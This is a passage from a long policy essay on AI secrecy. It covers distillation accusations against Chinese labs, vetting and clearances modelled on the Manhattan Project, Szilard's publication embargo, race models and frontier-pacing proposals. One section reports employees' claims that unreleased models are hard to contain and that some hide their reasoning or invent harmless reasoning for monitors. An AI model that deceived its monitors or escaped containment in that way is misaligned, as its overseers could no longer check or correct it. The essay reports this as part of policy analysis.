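For these reasons, distillation threatens a company's lead in finished models more than its lead in research. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Google researchers developed an early form of it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Google now distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash models.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is still about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, so its small share doesn't show that it gained little.

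The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Defense One (2026) noted that Kratsios named no companies. He also conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to publicly list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

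China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. In the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, O'Brien (2026) also pointed out that borrowing goes both ways, since the American company behind the coding tool Cursor had recently built a product on one of Moonshot's open models.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

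The advisory's account of DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and most of the other models didn't exist when R1 appeared in January 2025. It also leaves out o1. The company may have used the later models to update its own, but the list explains very little about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

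Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, had given a more cautious account in April. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, which lets them speed up or skip some stages of development. But she thought distillation was probably not the only or even the main reason they keep up. She also credited innovation by Chinese engineers, and warned of hacking and disloyal employees.

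The agencies may have secret evidence that Toner hasn't seen. Their published evidence shows that Chinese companies distilled a lot, which the companies presumably wouldn't have done if it were useless. It doesn't show how good the companies' models would have been without distillation. To find that out, somebody would have to train the same student model with and without the teacher model's answers and compare the results.

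The Chinese government's private reply became public in November. AsiaOne, citing an American official, reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Another US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, which is close to Toner's view.

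Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Those terms haven't kept the models' outputs from people the companies would refuse to serve. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

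### What it costs to reveal less

A developer can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 by showing users a summary instead of the full intermediate steps. This probably costs little revenue, since customers still get their answers, although some will prefer a model whose work they can check. The protection is limited because a rival can still train on those answers. Anthropic also caught Moonshot trying to reconstruct the reasoning that Claude didn't show.

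Identity checks hurt a company's business more because they get in the way of honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often impersonated and which a company would like to win as customers early. Anthropic also forgoes sales in China.

Detecting distillers by their behaviour is difficult because they are a small share of users. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and distillers control 24,000 of them, the number Anthropic reported. A detector that catches 99 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 24,000 distillers and 100,000 honest customers. Blocking every flagged account would be expensive, and checking each by hand would be slow. Toner expects many of the possible measures to flag legitimate use.

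The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. With the detector above, four out of five people receiving altered answers would be honest customers, and they might not know why the product had got worse. A company could lose more business from a reputation for doing this than from the distillation.

These defences have had mixed results. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June with classifiers meant to catch distillation, but the security agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from it to train its Kimi K3 model. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, calls distillation "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

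Restricting the release to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, offers more protection but gives up the mass market. Longpre expects cheap models that people run themselves to take over everyday tasks, while customers keep paying the leading companies for difficult, high-stakes work. If so, a company may lose less than it seems by restricting the release, because it could still charge a few vetted customers a high price for its best model.

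A company that doesn't release the model at all gives up every sale, at least for a time. The cost of a delay depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month until an open-weight rival matches it after four months, for a total of $400 million. If rivals catch up mainly by using and distilling the product, they can't start until it goes on sale, so a two-month delay only postpones the $400 million. If they catch up through their own research, they keep working during the delay, and the company permanently loses $200 million.

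So if the security agencies are right about distillation, withholding a model costs a company less than if Toner is right. Toner's view gets some support from early 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and some users called it a cheap alternative. A week is far too short to have distilled Opus 4.6 and trained a new model on the results, though Z.ai could have distilled older models. A company that withholds a model also loses sales to any other frontier company that releases an equally good one, however it was made.

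### Models that may never go on sale

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

They worry more about losing control of the models than about others copying them. They say the models have become hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version of it for the people monitoring them. One proposal is to stop selling frontier models and use them only inside the company. Some people want the companies to stop training new ones, while others think researchers can fix the problem. Several employees fear that executives will put profits first.

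The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article can't establish how common these views are. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed a model's training so it could improve security.

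Keeping a model internal doesn't keep its abilities secret either, if the company publishes the model's results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Every rival now knows that AI can do this. As with Hiroshima, the result was public before outsiders could examine how the developers had achieved it. Anyone can also train a model on the published proofs.

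Some people propose keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders narrower products for business, science and mathematics. A company could go further and sell only finished work, such as a repaired program or a list of promising drugs. This would make it more like Urenco, which sold enriched uranium but kept the centrifuges. Customers could no longer ask the model thousands of questions of their choosing, so distilling it would be much harder. The company would still have to trust its employees and contractors, which is how Urenco lost its centrifuge designs.

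## Who holds the knowledge: cleared weapons staff and the commercial AI workforce

A company's staff know much more than it reveals to its customers. The Manhattan Project employed far more people than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and most of them stayed only a short time. It was not the small group of physicists that people sometimes picture, which could have kept a secret more easily than a large commercial industry.

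### Half a million workers and 150 experts

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 active employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). It had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, which implies a typical stay of about five months.

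These departures did little harm, because most of the workers didn't know what they were building. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what the work was and learned only that it was secret. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand people.

In 1950 Gordon Dean said that only about 150 Americans knew how to make the bomb, but that "thousands upon thousands" knew its size, shape and appearance. Those facts were also top secret, but the Wanganui Chronicle reports that he thought them relatively unimportant. Even if all 150 experts had been on the wartime project, they would have been only about one in 3,300 of its workers. Dean gave this round number in a magazine interview, and it depends on how much someone must know to count as knowing how to make the bomb. Still, it suggests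 that a very large organisation can keep its most important knowledge among very few people.

### Clearances and compartments

A clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets. American investigators look into an applicant's past, and officials weigh things like foreign ties and money troubles. Compartments then limit which secrets a cleared person sees, so a chemist with a full clearance still can't read a warhead design unless the job requires it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests AI companies could adapt the US guidelines for granting clearances.

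Vetting on this scale takes a lot of work. According to Wellerstein, by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 name-check requests a month for the military as a whole, and it turned a Washington sports arena into a filing room. Oak Ridge and Hanford rejected a huge number of applicants.

Cleared staff sign an agreement to keep their work secret for life, and must submit what they later write about it for official review. Restricted Data has no expiry date, so a designer who retired decades ago still can't describe a warhead to a neighbour.

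Weapons scientists also had few other places to use what they knew. A bomb designer who left Los Alamos could continue that work only at another government laboratory, since no private company hired bomb designers. An AI researcher, by contrast, can often do similar work for a rival employer in the same city.

### Vetting people who handle pathogens

Biologists have a much narrower system. In American laboratories registered to hold the pathogens and toxins known as select agents, the FBI checks everyone who will have access to them. In the early 2020s, about 230 organisations were registered and several thousand people were approved. The check mostly covers fixed grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. Approval lasts up to three years.

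For the most dangerous agents, employers must also judge whether a person is suitable and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. One reason is that the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had authorised access to anthrax. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

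FBI approval lets a scientist handle the organism, but anyone may study its published genome. An approved scientist can normally teach, publish and change jobs without a lifelong duty of secrecy. If AI companies adopted this system, they would vet the people who can copy model weights and let everyone else talk. That might protect the weights fairly well, but it would do little to protect algorithmic insights.

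### Knowledge that leaves with people

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Many of the new jobs were in sales and product development, so the total doesn't show how many people understand how the company trains its models. If Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens need to know the details of any one breakthrough, an AI secret may have fewer holders than Dean's bomb did. But those holders can leave their employer much more easily than cleared weapons staff can and continue the same work elsewhere.

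California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the 19th century. A company there can sue a former employee who takes documents or discloses a trade secret, but it generally can't stop someone from joining a rival merely because they would inevitably draw on what they know.

Knowing what doesn't work is often the most useful knowledge. A researcher who has watched an expensive experiment fail can steer new colleagues away from it without copying a file or describing the old employer's methods. Courts would find it very hard to separate the secret from the researcher's general skill. Such advice could save a lot of computing, since most research computing goes to work other than final training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a 30-minute call, which may be enough to pass on even an insight that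 needs explaining.

AI researchers regularly move between competing companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new Superintelligence Labs. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had hired a prominent researcher who had led that Meta group.

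AI companies use pay to retain staff. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Shares that employees receive only after several years give them a good reason to stay, but a rival can offer to replace those shares.

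The earlier model of how long secrets last can be used to estimate how much this movement might shorten that time. Suppose 50 people know a technique, a tenth of them change jobs each year, and one in five of those who leave uses it for a competitor. That is one leak a year (50 × 0.1 × 0.2). If five other groups would each take ten years on average to find the technique independently, the secret would last an average of two years without leaks but only eight months with them. Telling 25 people instead of 50 would extend the eight months to a year. With thirty groups looking, halving the number of people told would add less than two weeks, so a company gains most from restricting techniques that few others are close to finding.

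Non-compete clauses can also help protect AI secrets by delaying staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts will enforce reasonable ones, and kept paying them while they waited. A year may be long enough for an AI secret, although weapons scientists must keep theirs for life. OpenAI may have kept the method behind o1 to itself for about ten months.

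### What clearances would cost

The American government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many would be ineligible, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but losing even a much smaller share would be serious. Just Security also cites a count in which 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Individual companies don't publish such figures. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, counts 219 approvals of H-1B visas, a common type for skilled workers, at Anthropic in fiscal years 2021 to 2026, but the count excludes permanent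 residents and people on other visas.

Clearances would also slow hiring. An investigation for a high-level clearance can take many months, and some AI secrets may not stay secret much longer than that. A company could give recruits less sensitive work in the meantime, as defence contractors do. But a six-month wait would cost more than £1 million per recruit, based on the average cost of OpenAI's British staff.

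The standard warning about excluding foreign experts is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties, which it never proved. Officials then kept him from leaving the country for five years, partly hoping his knowledge would go out of date, and deported him to China in 1955. He led the development of China's missiles, and by 1966 China had fired one with a live nuclear warhead.

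Five years may well have made Qian's American secrets stale, but he could still train engineers and run a large programme. Officials had focused mainly on the information he held. The case doesn't show that China would have had no missiles without him, since it also had Soviet help until 1960, and he might have returned eventually anyway. One mistaken rejection also doesn't settle how strict vetting should be, since Klaus Fuchs was mistakenly approved. The Manhattan Project needed so many of the world's best physicists that it couldn't be very choosy about their politics.

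*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raises the concern that if only conscientious AI developers run background checks, the people they reject will go to competitors who worry less about spies or dangerous AI. A law covering every American developer would remove that problem within the United States, but rejected researchers could still go abroad. China already recruits top foreign researchers, including some with no ties to the country.

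Just Security therefore proposes that companies vet people according to the damage they could do. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and official lists. Those who test unreleased models for weapons-related abilities would also be asked about their contacts with foreign governments, and the few who could move raw weights would face the most scrutiny. This looks far cheaper than clearing everyone, but it protects weights better than insights, because a researcher who knows a valuable training method might get only the lightest check.

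Even this plan needs help from the government. Under a California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report, so a spy could learn what the investigators had found. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 offered companies help with vetting. If federal agencies did the checks, they could keep the sensitive details to themselves and give the company only a recommendation on whether to grant someone access.

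A clearance system would give the government some power over a company's staff, which it could misuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. In its October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen. But Anthropic had already been in court with the administration that year, and a clearance system would give officials another way to put pressure on it.

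In the filing, the company also called talent one of its most important advantages and said that immigration limits could make hiring harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The administration has tried to charge employers $100,000 for some H-1B visas, although courts had blocked the fee. An American company that depends on foreign researchers could therefore lose some of them even without a clearance system.

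### AI companies are getting more secretive

AI companies have begun to use compartments of their own. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues were inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This resembles the third of RAND's five security levels, which includes code words, lists of authorised people and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. One company's practice doesn't show how well the others protect their research, and compartments of this kind aren't backed by criminal penalties.

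Companies also publish less than they did. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size and training method. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published the transformer in 2017, had later introduced a six-month delay for some strategically important papers. Academic research is still mostly open, and the NeurIPS conference alone accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. But universities can rarely afford frontier training runs, so an outsider can learn a lot about AI from published research without learning how the best models are made.

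AI companies are becoming more like weapons laboratories in these two respects. The freedom to change employers hasn't narrowed in the same way, at least in California, and it matters more for insights than the other two. Forbidding publication can even encourage researchers to leave, because they build their reputations on papers.

Using AI in research could eventually change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals otherwise. If AI systems run most of the experiments, fewer people will need to know the details, and the systems can't resign and join a competitor. So far the workforce is still large, and OpenAI was planning to nearly double its staff in 2026.

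Automation also creates a new way around compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted information to an employee without permission to see it. An AI research assistant, like Fuchs, may need broad access to do its job. Thousands of employees can question the assistant at once, so the company would have to restrict what the assistant tells each of them.

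## Keeping knowledge from adversaries and keeping it from every competitor

Clearances and compartments keep knowledge from outsiders while insiders go on using it. The Manhattan Project, for example, hid its research from Germany and Japan while building bombs as fast as it could. By contrast, some people want to withhold AI research because they think the whole field is moving too fast, and they want everyone to slow down, including whoever made the discovery.

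One way to tell these aims apart is by whether the discoverer uses what it hides. Suppose an AI company finds a training method that halves the compute it needs. If it keeps the method secret but trains its next model with it, the frontier still advances. Weapons secrecy and ordinary trade secrecy both work this way. A company that wanted to slow the field would have to leave the method unused as well as unpublished. Outsiders see no publication in either case, so a company protecting its profits can easily claim to be showing restraint.

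### Szilard's campaign

Before the war, physicists tried to organise secrecy themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in England, had worked out by the mid-1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

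In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that neutrons could split uranium. If each fission released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered "Nuts!" to a suggestion that the research be kept secret. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He said that some physicists might agree to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission work, but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

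Fermi and Szilard's group had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for a delay. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, the French would have to join in, because Columbia could read their results without sharing its own.

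On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to a friend on the French team. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing them. Meanwhile the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A competing group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the scheme. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it.

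The French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away and expected nuclear power first, so they needed publications to win funding for it. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. A mistaken press release made matters worse by reporting that the Washington group had published their discovery first. Joliot-Curie called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late.

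On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It convinced many physicists that one was possible. After *Nature* published it, a British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks it may have helped start official Soviet research too.

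A single refusal therefore ended the scheme, even though nearly every other important group outside the dictatorships had agreed to it. It is less clear how much time French agreement would have gained. Only a few laboratories could do the experiment, but Paris and Columbia had succeeded almost simultaneously, so someone in Germany might soon have succeeded too.

### The silence of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard wanted a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. An admiral at a committee meeting responded by suggesting that the physicists censor themselves.

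Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a doctoral thesis. Next came the graphite measurement that Aschenbrenner uses as his example. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few. After Fermi lost his temper with Szilard, George Pegram, the Columbia administrator who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, asked Fermi to keep the number secret. German physicists got the measurement wrong later that year and turned to heavy water instead, but they never had enough of it.

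Some historians doubt that this mistake was decisive. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project, argues that another German physicist traced the bad result to impurities, and that army officials still chose heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive. Weart says only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The silence also kept the information from allies. The French team was already committed to heavy water when it escaped to England, and the British followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

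The physicists nearly failed to withhold a more important result. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, partly by hinting at an official secrecy scheme that didn't yet exist. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection to fission.

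Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain, and it helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just become chairman of the National Research Council's subcommittee on uranium publications. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising eventual publication under the original date. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. The discoverers of plutonium later withheld their letters to the *Physical Review*. When the journal printed one in 1946, it included a note explaining the voluntary delay, which a book review in Inference (2021) quotes.

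Breit had several advantages over Szilard. France was collapsing, and even physicists who had recently opposed censorship now accepted it. Breit had an official position, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors. The war had already silenced most of the foreign groups Szilard had needed to persuade.

A halt in publication can also reveal that secret work is under way. Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet specialist who noticed the gap in American journals, was looking in 1942 for reactions to his own fission discovery. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. Spies were already reporting on the Western projects, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered. A similar gap would reveal less in AI today, because frontier companies already publish little about how they train models.

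Hatz cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace that credits Szilard's campaign with limited or ambiguous success at best, though the campaign probably contributed to later censorship. That assessment seems about right. Szilard wanted research to continue, with laboratories in friendly countries still sharing results, and in 1939 he helped get the American government interested in uranium.

### The unilateralist's curse

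The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the problem that the French refusal illustrates. Suppose that N groups all know something that would be harmful to publish, and any of them can publish it alone. Each considers the question in good faith, but has a probability p of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

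P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.05, the chance is 23 per cent for five groups and 64 per cent for twenty. To keep the overall risk with twenty groups at 5 per cent, each would have to get its own chance of error down to about 0.26 per cent. Nobody in this example is reckless. The outcome simply depends on whichever group most underestimates the harm. (In the earlier model of rediscovery, N counted groups still looking for a secret. Here they all have it.)

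Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position should often defer to the others, as Fermi did when he agreed to follow the majority. A shared committee like Breit's does the same thing more reliably. If twenty laboratories submit papers on the same finding to one committee with a 5 per cent chance of error, the overall risk of error is 5 per cent. But a committee can't help when researchers, like the two at Berkeley, don't realise they have anything to submit.

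The assumption that groups decide independently is doubtful. One release can make others much more likely, as when Fermi saw no point in holding back once the French had published. Groups that read the same arguments may also make the same mistake, which lowers the chance that one of them publishes alone but makes the majority's judgment less reliable. The calculation also assumes that publication is harmful. If the lone group is right that people need a warning, deferring to the others suppresses that warning.

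### Why restraint needs openness

Hiding a discovery from an enemy doesn't require the enemy's cooperation, but slowing a whole field requires competitors to cooperate, because a company that holds back alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it together. Each participant would need a way to check that the others had slowed down.

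The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union lacked this kind of trust. The United States proposed that an international organisation control the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On 1 August 1946, during the negotiations, President Truman signed the law that created Restricted Data. The United States was therefore tightening secrecy at home while asking the Soviet Union to open its nuclear industry to inspectors. More openness might not have saved the plan, since Stalin probably wanted his own bomb anyway. The same study attributes the later success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty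 to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, which gave both a reason to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a model to show why rivals who can't trust each other take fewer safety precautions. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures hostility between teams.

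Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to the follower of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (e = 1), that means s = 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If hostility falls to 0.4, the chance drops to 50 per cent. At that level of hostility, doubling the lead to 0.4 would remove the risk.

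Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This is only a limited argument against openness, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, while real companies and governments can. To keep an agreement, they need to know whether a rival is honouring it, which is different from knowing how close the rival is in capability.

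In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a wide lead can be dangerous too. They also find that safety investment can backfire, which affects decisions about secrecy. Sharing even safety techniques, which seem the obvious thing to share with a rival, could bring forward the deployment of an immature system by making it seem safe enough to use. Both models leave out so much that they are more useful for exposing hidden assumptions than for choosing a policy.

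### Opening up without giving the research away

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of progress that AI developers rarely share. It records how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve.

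In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki conceded that publishing the curve gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Rivals now know that OpenAI has sped up, but not how. In the Armstrong model, this kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous unless an agreement comes with it.

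Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit and still make its models much more capable.

Inspectors could check more than anyone can from a published number. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors. The evaluators could confirm that a company had kept a promise without revealing its methods to competitors. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. But an evaluator who worked at several companies would learn secrets from all of them, and could leak them as easily as an employee could. The difficulty is greater between countries. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex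 safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. One argument for this plan is that a longer American lead would leave more room to slow down. But Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to preserve that lead, much as the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

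### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

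The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller benefit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The benefit is small mainly because the company's other research continues.

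Another of Anthropic's experiments is a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to improve the next ones. In the same model, this has more effect than a single postponed training run because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day one. The effect is limited because researchers can go on using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

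On a pessimistic reading, the estimated delay of two to three days was little more than a gesture. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and gaining one year would take roughly 120 to 180 such delays. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had delayed anything at all, or had just reached a point in its normal cycle where it wanted the chips for post-training. Outsiders can't tell from an announcement, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

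On the more favourable reading, the estimate measures the wrong thing. It concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic wanted to protect and align one model better before training it. The staff get the full six weeks for that work, and preventing even one theft of the weights would do far more good than a three-day delay. The low figure may even be encouraging, because it suggests that a rival could do the same without falling far behind in research. A slower leader also holds back some of its followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

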